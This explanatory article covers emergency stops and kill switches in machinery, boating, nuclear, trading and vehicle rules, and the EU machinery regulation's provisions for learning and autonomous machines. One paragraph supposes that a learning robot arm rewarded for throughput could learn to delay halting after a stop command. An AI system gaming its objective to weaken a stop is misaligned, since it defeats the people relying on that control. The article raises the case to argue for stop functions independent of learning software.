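# Kill switches and emergency stop mandates in machinery, trading and vehicle regulation, and what carries over to AI

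## What does it mean to require that a machine can be stopped?

A kill switch is a control that quickly halts a machine or process when normal shutdown is too slow or no longer works. Engineers usually use other names for it, such as emergency stop, cut-off switch or trip. Legislators and regulators require one in some form on factory machines, in chemical plants and nuclear reactors, on small motorboats, in the trading systems of financial firms and in self-driving cars. These rules come from different authorities with different accidents in mind, and the term covers devices that work in quite different ways.

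A conveyor belt runs over rollers called idlers, and the closing gap where belt and roller meet, the nip point, can pull in a hand or a sleeve. *Serious accident at a conveyor idler*, a circular to British mine managers by Wing, an inspector of mines, described a fitter whose arm went into the nip of a belt 1.37 metres wide during maintenance. He could not free himself. People nearby stopped the belt, but they still needed pull-lifts, a kind of hand-operated hoist, to get him out. Wing thought the man could easily have died had nobody been working close by.

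The stop worked, but someone other than the man in danger operated it, and his arm was still in the machine afterwards. A guard over the nip would have kept his arm out. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, came to much the same view about mines. Its *Belt Conveyor Fatal Nip Hazards* says earlier campaigns had tried better fixings for the outer guards and emergency stop cables linked to those guards, but none of these worked as well as guards fitted right at the nip. The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), accordingly ranks the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards. That backup still matters because guards can leave gaps. Manufacturing Management's *Don’t be caught off guard* describes a 2009 case in which a conveyor drive in a Welsh factory caught a 25-year-old worker's scarf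 and hair, putting her in hospital for three months. The guard did not fully enclose the moving parts, and there was no stop button, though one could have lessened her injuries.

### Four devices with one name

The emergency stop proper is the button on the wall, or the cord along the belt, that a person operates when they see danger. The International Organization for Standardization's technical standard, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines it partly as a stop started by a single human action. It therefore works only if someone is present, has noticed the danger and can reach the control, and Wing's fitter met only two of those conditions.

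A trip shuts equipment down automatically when a sensor reading, such as pressure or temperature, crosses a set limit, so no person has to notice the problem. The American rule for nuclear reactors, *Technical specifications* in the Code of Federal Regulations, uses both a safety limit that the plant must not exceed and a setting for the automatic device. The operator has to choose that setting so that protective action corrects the situation before the plant reaches the safety limit. The gap between the two gives the equipment time to act. However, a trip responds only to what somebody thought to measure. A conveyor motor that trips on overload would probably keep running if the belt caught someone's arm, since an arm adds very little load to a heavy belt.

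Others use "kill switch" to mean a power held outside the firm, which lets a regulator or police officer halt a system whether or not its operator agrees. The reactor rule gives the regulator a related power over restarts. When a plant exceeds a safety limit, the licence holder must shut the reactor down and may not resume operation until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorizes it. The company's own staff and equipment carry out the shutdown, so the commission has less control than it would with a switch in its own office, but it also doesn't need to understand the plant's condition minute by minute.

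Another kind of control, the dead-man device, stops the machine when a person or a signal disappears. Small motorboats have one. As the U.S. Coast Guard's *Engine Cut-off Switch* explains, the operator usually wears a coiled cord attached to a switch at the helm, and a fall overboard pulls the cord and cuts the engine. This protects the operator from the propeller, whose three blades can strike 160 times in a second at 3,200 revolutions a minute. The magazine Boating notes that these switches were formerly called "kill switches". A signal can replace the cord. The European Union's regulation requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time.

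A stop button leaves the machine running until someone presses it, whereas a dead-man device stops the machine whenever its signal is lost. A patch of bad radio reception will therefore halt a machine that was working properly.

A law that required "a kill switch" without defining it could mean any of these four, and each leaves different people unprotected. For example, someone who has been thrown from a boat cannot press a button, and the cord does not protect a swimmer in front of the bow while the operator is still at the wheel.

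### Safe states, false stops and shared faults

Cutting the power often makes a machine safe, but not always. A magnetic chuck grips a workpiece by magnetism, and if its power fails while the piece is spinning, the piece comes loose. ISO therefore warns that chucks and brakes may have to keep running through an emergency stop. The designer is aiming for the safe state, in which the stopped system no longer threatens harm. Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state*, a page on an engineers' forum, quotes the process industry's standard definition, "state of the process when safety is achieved", which is close to circular. The comment beneath it is more useful. It explains that some processes are safe only while they keep running, and others have to pass through several states to reach a safe one. Somebody therefore has to work out each machine's safe state beforehand.

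Fail-safe describes a design in which a fault, or a loss of power or signal, leads to the safe state. *Fail-safe Systems*, from the electrical engineers' professional body IEEE, traces the idea to railway signalling in the late nineteenth century, where a broken wire or a failed relay made the signal show "stop". This works because the signal needs current to show "proceed". Conveyor cords can follow the same principle. *Conveyor Guarding and stops/pull wires*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, calls for the belt to stop when someone pulls the wire in any direction, and also when the wire breaks, goes slack or is missing. A simpler cord that only closed a contact when pulled would look the same, but it could not stop the belt after it snapped.

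A fail-safe system fails into a state that someone has chosen as safe, and if they chose badly, it will reliably fail into the wrong one. A note in *fail-safe* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, Electropedia, advises users to define the safe conditions for the particular application.

Latching means that a stop command persists until someone deliberately resets it. A worker who pulls a conveyor's stop cord and then lets go to help a trapped colleague needs the belt to stay still. The Washington Administrative Code's *Provide emergency stops on conveyors* requires a manual reset and forbids any override from another location, so that a supervisor in a distant control room who sees only that production has halted cannot restart the belt during the rescue.

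A spurious trip is a shutdown that occurs when there is no danger. Suppose a plant shuts down when any two of its three sensors report trouble. If one sensor sticks at the alarm value, the plant keeps running, but if a second one sticks, it shuts down even though nothing is wrong with the process. The example comes from IADC Lexicon's *Critical Safe Failure*, an entry in the drilling contractors' association's glossary. Engineers call such faults "safe failures" because they push the system towards its protective action. A companion entry, IADC Lexicon's *Safe Failure*, adds that a failure is safe only with regard to a given safety function. The plant may still lose a day's production, or the stop may cause trouble further down the line. Fail-safe design causes some of these stops, because a belt designed to halt whenever a wire breaks will do so even when there is no danger.

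The remaining idea is common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent protections together. A flood, for example, can disable two emergency pumps in the same basement. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) notes that this possibility reduces the value of having spares. As an invented example, suppose a plant has two shutdown channels, each of which fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are unrelated, both channels fail together once in 10,000 times. If one failure in ten instead has a cause that disables both channels, such shared failures happen once in 1,000 times, and adding the unrelated failures brings the total to about once in 925. The second channel then makes a failed shutdown roughly nine times less likely, instead of the hundred times the owner expected. The Code of Federal Regulations requires American reactor operators to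 report any event in which a single cause disables two independent channels of a system that shuts the reactor down.

### Seven questions to ask of any stop rule

These terms let us compare a boat, a reactor and a trading desk by asking the same seven questions about each.

1. What sets off the stop? It may be a person's judgement, a measured value, an order from outside or the loss of a signal. The answer can be mixed, as with the conveyor wire that works when someone pulls it and also when it breaks.
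2. Who may use it? On a conveyor it is anyone within reach, which is what saved Wing's fitter. Where a needless stop is expensive or dangerous, there is a case for confining the control to a few trained people, at the price of waiting for one of them.
3. What exactly does it halt? Washington's stop must control its own conveyor directly and must not depend on stopping other equipment first. The European Union looks at the same problem from the other end and requires the stop to reach linked equipment too, if that equipment would be dangerous when left running.
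4. How fast does it work? Faster is not always better, since a heavy load that halts abruptly can swing or topple. The time that counts also starts earlier than the machine's own stopping time, at the moment when the danger arises, and includes however long somebody takes to notice it and decide.
5. What state does it leave? A stationary belt may still hold an arm. A boat with its engine off drifts, which is fine on a quiet lake and less so near rocks.
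6. How independent is it of the thing it stops? If the signal from the button passes through the same controller that has gone wrong, the fault that created the danger may also have disabled the remedy. This is common-cause failure again, and it is easy to overlook, because such a button works every time anyone tests it on a healthy machine.
7. Who may restart? On a conveyor it is whoever resets the device, after an inspection if they follow the practice that OHS Insider, a workplace-safety publication, describes. For a reactor that has exceeded a safety limit it is a federal commission.

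### Having a stop and having to use it

A rule can require that a machine be capable of stopping or that somebody actually stop it. American boating law illustrates the difference because it added the two duties at different times. Since December 2019, the U.S. Code has required anyone who installs the engine and starting controls on a recreational boat under 26 feet long, above a modest level of thrust, to fit a cut-off switch. This probably changed little, since most American builders had been fitting the switch voluntarily for decades, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. The trade magazine Trade Only Today described compliance as the main problem, since nearly all boats already had a switch. Since April 2021, a second duty has required the operator to use the link connecting them to the switch when the boat is planing (skimming over the water) or otherwise moving above displacement speed,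 with exceptions such as for boats whose main helm is inside an enclosed cabin.

The duty to use the switch is harder to enforce than the duty to install it, because an inspector can check for a switch in a showroom, but only someone on the water can see whether the operator has attached the cord.

Reactor law goes further and removes most of the discretion. An operator must shut down the reactor if it exceeds a safety limit. For a lesser breach, where equipment falls below the level needed for safe operation, the operator may instead follow a remedy that the licence allows. Under the same American rule, the operator of a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel need not shut down if doing so would further reduce the margin of safety. Anyone drafting a duty to stop has to decide what happens when stopping is more dangerous than continuing.

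Machinery law, by contrast, mostly requires that a stop exist and work. The European regulation governs how manufacturers design and build machines, and it does not fix when a worker must press the stop. To make that decision easier, ISO asks for a design in which nobody has to think through the consequences before pressing. Workplace law sets the duties for using conveyors. Wing reminded mine owners of a 1998 British regulation that requires them to arrange for maintenance to be done with the equipment shut down, unless the work can be done without risk or other measures protect the people doing it. The belt in his accident could be stopped, and people did stop it, but the regulation applies earlier, when a man was about to work beside a moving idler.

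### Why each sector has its own rule

No single law covers machinery, trading and vehicles, and the limits of the European Union's machinery regulation show some of the reasons. The regulation defines machinery as an assembly with at least one moving part, which leaves out trading algorithms. Financial law separately requires trading firms to have kill functionality, the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. Article 2 excludes motor vehicles that come under the Union's separate vehicle law, as well as machinery made for nuclear installations where conformity "may undermine the nuclear safety of that installation". These exclusions seem to reflect the fact that a way of stopping that is safe in one setting can be dangerous in another. A lathe can halt where it stands, but a driverless car in the fast lane has to reach what vehicle rules call a minimal risk condition,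 a stable, stopped state. Even within the machinery regulation, the general section on stopping does not apply to the travelling function of mobile machines, which have their own braking rules. When a crane is mounted on a lorry, the regulation covers the crane but not the lorry.

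## What must an emergency stop on a machine do, and how is it built?

Section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III of the European Union's machinery regulation covers the emergency stop. Manufacturers must follow it from 20 January 2027, when, according to the technical publisher Certifico, the regulation replaces Directive 2006/42/EC. Little will change for people who design stop buttons, because the old directive (European Union, 2019, consolidated version) contains the same section almost word for word. *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive*, from the American standards institute NIST, lists much the same requirements for an even earlier directive. The regulation's new requirements for machines that learn or move by themselves do not change the section.

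The rules around the emergency stop have changed a little more. The directive required a machine under wireless control to stop automatically whenever it lost the correct signal. The regulation requires only that a lost or faulty connection not lead to a hazardous situation, except for remote-controlled mobile machines, which have special rules. That seems to allow a machine to finish a movement when stopping halfway would be more dangerous. Control systems must now also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard, which presumably includes attempts to block a stop.

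The European Commission's guide to the old directive is still the best official explanation of the passage on emergency stops, because that passage has barely changed. A new guide is in preparation, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* describes only four finished chapters, none on emergency stops. Neither the old guide nor the new one is legally binding.

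### What the device has to do

The control must be easy to identify, clearly visible and quick to reach. It is usually red on a yellow background, since a split second may matter. A mushroom-shaped button suits someone with a free hand, but if the machine could catch both hands, the European Commission prefers a foot control or a bar that another part of the body can press. Some controls belong inside the danger zone, because someone the operator can't see may need to stop the machine from starting.

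Easy access also makes accidental presses more likely. Manufacturers of construction machinery, for example, sometimes put a collar around the button to keep debris and elbows from hitting it. The Commission's guide rejects full collars in principle, but a manufacturer may show by testing that a particular one is suitable.

The device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. These demands can conflict, so the guide accepts several methods. The designer may cut the power at once, use it to brake the machine before cutting it, or keep some components powered after the stop so that nothing falls.

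Stopping the machine may not be enough. In Wing's conveyor accident, the fitter's arm was still in the belt after it stopped. Where necessary, the device must therefore trigger or permit "safeguard movements", such as opening the gap that has trapped someone. Other equipment may have to keep running, such as the cooling systems and dust extractors mentioned in the guide.

The passage requires the stop command to latch, meaning that it stays in force until someone releases the button. It must also be impossible to engage the device without sending a stop command. Otherwise a button could click into its pressed position while the machine kept running, and anyone looking at it would think the machine was safe to approach. Releasing the button must only permit a restart, so somebody still has to use the ordinary start control. The guide adds that a stop command must survive a power cut, since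 the machine could otherwise start moving when the electricity returned.

The emergency stop must work in every operating mode. Many machines have a setting mode in which an operator works with a guard open. Choosing that mode disables all the other modes, but it must not disable the emergency stop. The guide applies this rule to the flap stop, found on small machines such as bench drills. A yellow flap with a red button on it covers the ordinary start and stop buttons, and hitting the flap presses the stop button underneath. The Commission does not accept the flap stop as an emergency stop because it works only while the flap is closed, and someone can leave the flap open.

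Under ISO's standard, the emergency stop overrides all other functions of the machine, but it must not interfere with other protective functions, such as releasing trapped people or putting out a fire.

On a production line, an emergency stop button may stop the whole line or only a section. The guide allows a line to have several zones, each with its own emergency stops, if the manufacturer clearly marks which machines belong to which zone. Equipment still running in one zone must not endanger people in a zone that has stopped.

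Finally, the device is only a backup because, according to the guide, it "does not itself provide protection". It lets a person act once the other measures have failed to prevent a dangerous situation. A manufacturer therefore can't fit an emergency stop instead of guarding a blade.

### Machines that need no emergency stop

One of the regulation's two exceptions covers machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures the danger requires.

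An emergency stop is judged here against the machine's normal stop. A large rotating drum may already brake as hard as its frame can bear when the operator presses the ordinary stop control. A separate emergency stop button could not safely stop it any sooner. Braking harder might tip the drum over or break it apart, which are the dangers the guide gives as examples. The exception therefore applies to some very dangerous machines as well as to harmless ones.

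Some machines have no separate emergency stop because one would not stop them any faster. The guide requires the normal stop control on these machines to be as visible and quick to reach as an emergency stop, so that even someone who does not know the machine, such as a passer-by, can find it.

The other exception covers portable machines that the operator holds or guides by hand, such as a drill. A red button on the casing would add little, since the operator's hands are already on the controls. The European Union's directive generally requires that the operator be able to start and stop such a tool without letting go of the handles, and that the manufacturer prevent the risk of it continuing to run after the operator releases them. A trigger that springs back when released can meet both requirements.

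### Normal stops, operational stops and isolation

The regulation sets out four ways to stop a machine. The emergency stop is one of them, and much of its design makes sense only in comparison with the other three.

The normal stop brings the machine safely to a complete halt at the end of a job or when something seems wrong. It takes priority over the start controls, so that one worker's start command cannot override another's stop. Once the machine has halted, the control system must cut the energy supply to the actuators (the motors and cylinders that produce movement). According to the guide, this prevents a fault in the controls from restarting the machine.

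Some machines take a long time to get ready again after their energy is cut, so the regulation permits an operational stop that leaves the actuators powered. The control system must then monitor and maintain the standstill. This monitoring is a safety function because it provides the protection that cutting the power would have provided.

A machine must also have a means of isolating it from all its energy sources for maintenance, including electricity, compressed air and hydraulic pressure. Workers must be able to lock the isolator if reconnection could endanger someone, and to release any stored energy safely. Unplugging a machine is enough if the worker can see from every accessible point that the plug stays out.

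Someone about to reach into a machine needs to isolate it and lock the isolation in place, even if the emergency stop is latched. The emergency stop usually acts only on the control circuit and the supply to certain actuators. Pressure may remain in a pipe, and a colleague can release the button.

On some machines, the main supply switch also serves as the emergency stop. It is coloured red on yellow and placed within the operator's reach. The European Commission treats this arrangement as an exception and recommends an ordinary emergency stop device wherever possible.

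### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

Engineers describe these ways of stopping with three categories from IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

- In a category 0 stop, the control system removes power from the actuators immediately. The machine then coasts to a halt or a mechanical brake stops it.
- In a category 1 stop, the actuators keep their power while they bring the machine to a controlled halt. The control system removes the power once the machine has stopped.
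- In a category 2 stop, the actuators bring the machine to a controlled halt and keep their power afterwards.

The better category depends on the machine, so a higher number does not mean a better stop. Category 0 is the simplest and depends on the fewest parts, but it can be slow. A heavy roller without a brake may turn for a long time after its motor loses power, while the same motor under control could brake it in a second or two. Category 1 stops the roller sooner, but it relies on the motor's electronics during the emergency. Designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay whether or not the braking has worked.

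ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, allows only categories 0 and 1. The reason can be inferred from the Commission's guide, which explains that the actuators still have power during an operational stop (category 2), so a fault in the control system could restart them. An emergency stop may be a response to such a fault, and people may have their hands in the machine. Once the power is removed, their safety no longer depends on the controls working correctly.

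### From the button to the motor

The usual button contains a pair of electrical contacts that stay closed while the machine runs. Current flows through them continuously until someone presses the button or a wire breaks, so the circuit is fail-safe against broken wires.

A surge of current may weld an emergency stop's contacts together. If only a weak spring pulls them apart, they may stay closed after someone presses the button. The European Commission therefore calls for direct opening action, in which a rigid part transmits the force of the hand directly to the contacts and breaks the weld.

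Many machines have two sets of contacts behind the emergency stop button, each in its own circuit, or channel. A safety relay, a small unit separate from the machine's ordinary controller, monitors both channels and stops the machine if either one opens. If only one opens, the relay also blocks a restart, because the mismatch reveals a fault.

The relay controls two contactors, which are heavy electrical switches placed one after the other in the motor's supply. Either can cut the power alone, so if one welds shut, the other still stops the motor. The relay checks through a separate contact that both have opened, and it blocks the next start if one has not. Without that check, the first weld would go unnoticed, and the machine would keep running with only one working contactor until that one failed too.

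Both sets of contacts still share one button. If its head breaks off, or the contact block comes loose from the back of the panel, both channels may stay closed. The relay cannot detect this common-cause failure because both circuits appear normal. Some manufacturers add another contact that opens when the block comes loose.

### How reliable must it be?

ISO 13849-1, the standard on the safety-related parts of control systems, expresses reliability in five performance levels, from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average rate of dangerous failures per hour. For an emergency stop, a dangerous failure is one that leaves the machine running when someone presses the button. Faults that stop the machine without cause do not count toward this rate.

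| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time to one failure, in continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | about 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 to 10 | about 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 | about 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The designer chooses the required level based on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could avoid it. ISO 13850 requires at least level c for an emergency stop. A single channel of well-proven components can reach level c, but level e in practice requires two monitored channels.

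The calculation takes into account the arrangement of the channels, the expected life of their components, the share of dangerous faults that the monitoring detects, and protection against common-cause failures. Designers score this protection using the standard's checklist of measures, such as keeping the cables of the two channels apart, and a two-channel design must score at least 65 points out of 100. The standard also sorts the arrangements into "categories", which are unrelated to stop categories 0, 1 and 2.

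A failure rate per hour can make a rarely used device look more reliable than it is. Suppose an emergency stop fails dangerously once in a million hours, which is the better end of level c, and nobody presses it for ten years, or about 87,600 hours. If nothing reveals the fault in the meantime, the chance that the button won't work when somebody needs it is about 8 percent. Much of the monitoring in a two-channel circuit works only when the contacts move, so even with better electronics, somebody has to press the button from time to time to check that it works.

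### Which editions apply?

Of these standards, the one for the button itself was revised most recently. In February 2026, a new edition of IEC 60947-5-5, the product standard for latching emergency stop devices, replaced the 1997 edition. The IEC (2026) lists a review of the latch test among the changes. The current edition of ISO 13850 dates from 2015, and ISO placed it under periodic review in October 2025. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 replaced the 2015 edition.

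When the IEC (2026) reissued the IEC 60204 series in July, it still offered the 2016 edition of IEC 60204-1, which covers electrical equipment, with a 2021 amendment. CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, adopted that amendment only recently, in *EN 60204-1:2018+A1:2025* (2025). National bodies have until 30 April 2028 to withdraw conflicting standards.

These standards are not law, but when the Commission cites a European standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission has to make these citations again for the new regulation. It had not yet adopted the first decision to do so in April 2026, according to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises it. A manufacturer also has to check for a standard specific to its type of machine, because ISO gives that standard precedence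 over the general one.

### How far does the machine travel first?

None of these figures covers the time before anyone presses the button. An invented example shows how much that time matters.

Suppose a machine part is moving at 2 metres per second and, once the brake engages, slows evenly to a halt in 0.4 seconds. Its average speed while braking is 1 metre per second, so it travels 0.4 metres. If a person needs one second to notice the danger, decide and press the button, the part travels 2 metres before braking starts, and 2.4 metres in all.

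A light curtain, a row of light beams that sends a stop signal when something interrupts it, might react in 0.03 seconds. The part then moves 0.06 metres before braking starts and 0.46 metres in total. The brake is the same in both cases, and nearly all of the difference comes from the person's reaction time.

Even a brake that stopped the part instantly would leave the 2 metres it travels during the person's one-second delay. One second is optimistic, because it assumes that somebody is watching and has a hand near the button. If nobody notices for five seconds, the part travels 10.4 metres, which for most machines means repeating the dangerous movement several times.

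The designer also knows all of the light curtain's times in advance, which is a further advantage. In the example, the movement ends 0.43 seconds after the beam is interrupted. A person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that design standards commonly assume, covers about 0.69 metres in that time. If the designer puts the curtain at least that far from the danger, with some allowance for an arm reaching through, the part will have stopped before the person gets there. For a machine that takes minutes to run down, the distance would be impractically long, and the regulation requires movable guards that lock shut until the danger has passed.

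There is no such distance for a button, because its largest delay depends on whoever is nearby, and nobody can specify or test that delay in the factory. This is the best argument for treating the button as a backup. For the same reason, the European Commission classes a light curtain as a protective device that cannot count as the emergency stop, which the manufacturer must provide in addition. The button is still useful for dangers that no sensor was set up to detect, if someone sees them in time.

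### American rules

Emergency stops in the United States are engineered similarly, but the legal requirements differ. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, imposes duties mainly on employers, while the European regulation addresses manufacturers. OSHA has no general rule that every machine must have an emergency stop. Its general machine rule, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires guarding, and emergency stops appear in rules for particular equipment. On construction sites, for example, a conveyor's emergency stop switch must prevent a restart until someone resets that switch.

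The technical detail comes from NFPA 79, the National Fire Protection Association's electrical standard for industrial machinery. It uses the same three stop categories and also limits the emergency stop to categories 0 and 1. It is voluntary unless a law, a local code or a contract makes it binding, so a machine in an American factory may have the same emergency stop as a European machine because the buyer asked for it.

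For maintenance, OSHA is at least as strict as the European Union. Under its hazardous energy rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, push buttons and other control-circuit devices do not count as energy-isolating devices. Where the rule applies, pressing the emergency stop is not enough before a mechanic reaches into the machine; the employer must also have the energy supply isolated and locked or tagged.

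## What do the new EU machinery rules ask of machines that learn or move by themselves?

An emergency stop button suits a machine that stays in one place and keeps behaving as it did when the manufacturer tested it. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021), the old directive had no requirements for mobile machines without a driver, meaning someone who rides on the machine, walks beside it or guides it by remote control. The Commission was also concerned about whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before selling a product. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 adds rules on both points.

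### Machines that learn

The rules on learning cover machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", a term that the regulation's list of definitions does not include. A packing robot that keeps adjusting its movements from experience after delivery surely qualifies. A camera system that the manufacturer trained in the factory and then froze is a harder case, since it does not change in use. According to IBF Solutions' *Short information*, industry representatives consider the meaning unsettled.

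Suppose the packing robot is an arm that learns to load boxes onto a pallet faster. Its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, so it may find a shorter path from the conveyor to the pallet, but not one that swings over a walkway. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. A stop button alone can't do this, because an arm that has learned a dangerous movement will repeat it after the next restart. The regulation doesn't specify a method, but restoring an earlier version of the software would be one.

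The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during the learning phase. This clause covers all machine control systems, whether or not they learn. If the arm has to slow to 0.25 metres per second when somebody comes near, it may learn to move more slowly than that, but not to move at 0.4. The simplest way to ensure this is probably to store the limit where the learning software cannot change it.

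The clause on stopping is equally general. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command. The old directive has the same rule, but learning makes it harder to satisfy. If the arm's software learns by maximising the number of boxes moved per hour, every stop lowers its score, so it could learn to finish each movement before halting the arm. The designer therefore has to keep the stop function independent of anything the software can adjust.

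Fixed limits partly address the Commission's concern about assessing risks in advance. The risk assessment must include hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale. Nobody can list everything the arm might learn, but the manufacturer can decide where the arm must never go and test that boundary before delivery. The boundary doesn't prevent dangerous behaviour inside it, such as a new grip that is quicker but sometimes drops a box.

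On self-evolving machines, software that performs safety functions must record data about its safety decisions and keep the data available for a year. The record is only for demonstrating that the machine complies when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The clause does not give injured workers or safety representatives a right to see it. All machines must also keep a separate log of interventions and safety software versions, which runs for five years after each upload.

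If a self-evolving system itself protects people, for example by deciding whether someone is standing in the way, it also needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this purpose. The requirement does not apply if a robot arm learns only its packing movements and an ordinary light curtain protects people.

### Tampering and lost connections

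A stop that depends on software can fail if somebody changes the software. Section 1.1.9 requires manufacturers to identify the software and data that are critical for safety and to protect them against both deliberate and accidental corruption, such as a technician uploading the wrong speed limit. The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software it is running and must collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not.

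In its *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), the manufacturers' association CECIMO asked for a postponement because firms and authorities might interpret the requirements differently when these have to fit with other new laws. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed a related industry request to postpone section 1.1.9 until 11 December 2027 and delay the outside assessment of AI safety functions.

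Like the rule on wireless control, section 1.2.6 requires that a lost connection not create a hazard. It also covers power cuts and the return of power or the connection. The machine must not start unexpectedly, drop what it is holding or fail to carry out a stop command already given. Its protective devices must either stay fully effective or trigger a stop.

### What a remote supervisor may do

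The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. "Where relevant", such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from it remotely. The function must allow the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, so the supervisor cannot use it to drive the machine through its ordinary work or switch off a sensor.

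The supervisor can give even these orders only while the protective devices are working and the machine's movement and working area are visible, directly or indirectly (presumably by camera). These conditions make sense for starting a machine but are odd for stopping one. Read literally, the clause prevents a supervisor whose camera has failed from stopping the machine remotely, although stopping it unseen is usually safer than letting it run. Perhaps the drafters expected the machine's own sensors to deal with that case.

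The supervisor does not have to watch all the time, since the regulation describes the surveillance as "non permanent", but the machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need a person. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active. This resembles the dead-man device on a boat, except that it seems to depend on the equipment and not on the person, so the machine would keep running if the supervisor fell asleep at a working console.

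The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even while it carries out a supervisor's order. If the supervisor orders a start while a worker is crouching out of the camera's view, the machine still has to avoid hitting the worker. Depending on the risk assessment, it must work in an enclosed and guarded zone, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or both.

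Section 1.2.4 does not apply to the travelling function, so its emergency stop clause covers an arm mounted on a mobile robot but not the robot's wheels. The wheels fall under section 3.3.3, which requires brakes that are safe at every permitted speed, load and slope. Where safety requires it, the machine must also have an independent emergency device in case the main brakes fail. The section gives the main braking control to "the driver", but a driverless machine has no driver, so it is unclear whether a passer-by must be able to stop the wheels by pressing a button. Many warehouse robots have such a button anyway.

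### When the link fails

A hypothetical example shows how these clauses work together. A warehouse robot is carrying a pallet at 1.5 metres per second when its radio link to the supervisor drops.

Remote-controlled machines must stop when their validation signal is missing, but no equivalent rule covers autonomous machines, so the manufacturer has to decide how long the signal can be absent before the link counts as lost. Suppose a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second expects a signal every half second and begins to brake after 1.5 seconds without one. It travels 2.25 metres before braking and, if it slows evenly at 1 metre per second squared, about 1.1 metres more, for a total of about 3.4 metres. The robot's own sensors still have to protect anyone in its path during that time.

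The robot must not brake so hard that the pallet slides off, and any clamp must keep its grip. The robot must still obey a stop command that arrived just before the link failed. If the command was lost, the robot will stop only through its own response to losing the link.

The regulation is less clear about where the robot should stop. A lost connection must not create a hazard, and a robot that halts in front of a fire exit is a hazard, so there is a case for letting it continue to a clear spot. But a machine must not be able to operate without an active supervisory function, which suggests that it should stop at once. The regulation includes moving to a safe position, but as an order from the supervisor, who can no longer give it. A manufacturer could argue that a short drive to a parking bay is part of stopping. Because the regulation doesn't settle this, the manufacturer would have to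 justify the choice in the risk assessment.

When the link returns, the robot must not start unexpectedly. But a machine in automatic mode may restart after a stoppage without anyone intervening if this creates no hazard. The robot could therefore resume its trip once its sensors show a clear path, whereas a latched emergency stop would keep it still.

A weeding robot on a farm has the same problem more often, because mobile coverage is patchy. If the link drops 20 times a day and each stop lasts three minutes, the farmer loses an hour a day to unnecessary stops. Waiting ten seconds before braking would avoid many of them, but at the same speed the robot would travel 15 metres without a supervisor able to intervene. A robot that sprays pesticide must also not leak while spraying is stopped. Driverless tractors may fall outside these rules, because the regulation excludes tractors covered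 by the EU's separate tractor law, though it doesn't exclude the machinery mounted on them.

### The move out of the AI Act's direct reach

Some of these machines also fall under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the AI Act and the machinery regulation apply together. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, so the consolidated text of the machinery regulation dated 29 May 2026 does not include the change.

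Annex I of the AI Act sorts product laws into two sections. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys and medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the Act relies mainly on each sector's own law to incorporate them. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the machinery regulation by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts itself. The additions must reflect the AI Act's core requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight, as well as its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to the act and can extend this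 by another two, so the Commission would need to finish by about spring 2028. No draft seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

From January 2027 until then, the machinery regulation's own rules apply, including those on self-evolving machines. A manufacturer may also use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that its high-risk AI meets Annex III of the machinery regulation.

### Is this simplification or a gap?

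The argument for the move is that one machine should not have to meet two sets of rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the example of a manufacturer that would have had to assess its AI safety component under the AI Act, then assess the complete machine, including that component, under the machinery regulation. The two laws also overlap, to a lesser extent, on record-keeping. The machinery regulation requires data on safety decisions to be kept for a year, while the AI Act requires providers to keep logs for at least six months.

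It is less certain that the overlap was serious enough to justify the move. Recital 42 of the Omnibus warns of overlaps between the two laws, but recital 37 describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them" and lists three articles that already let firms combine the paperwork. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus did not cover machinery, as Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade notes in its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026).

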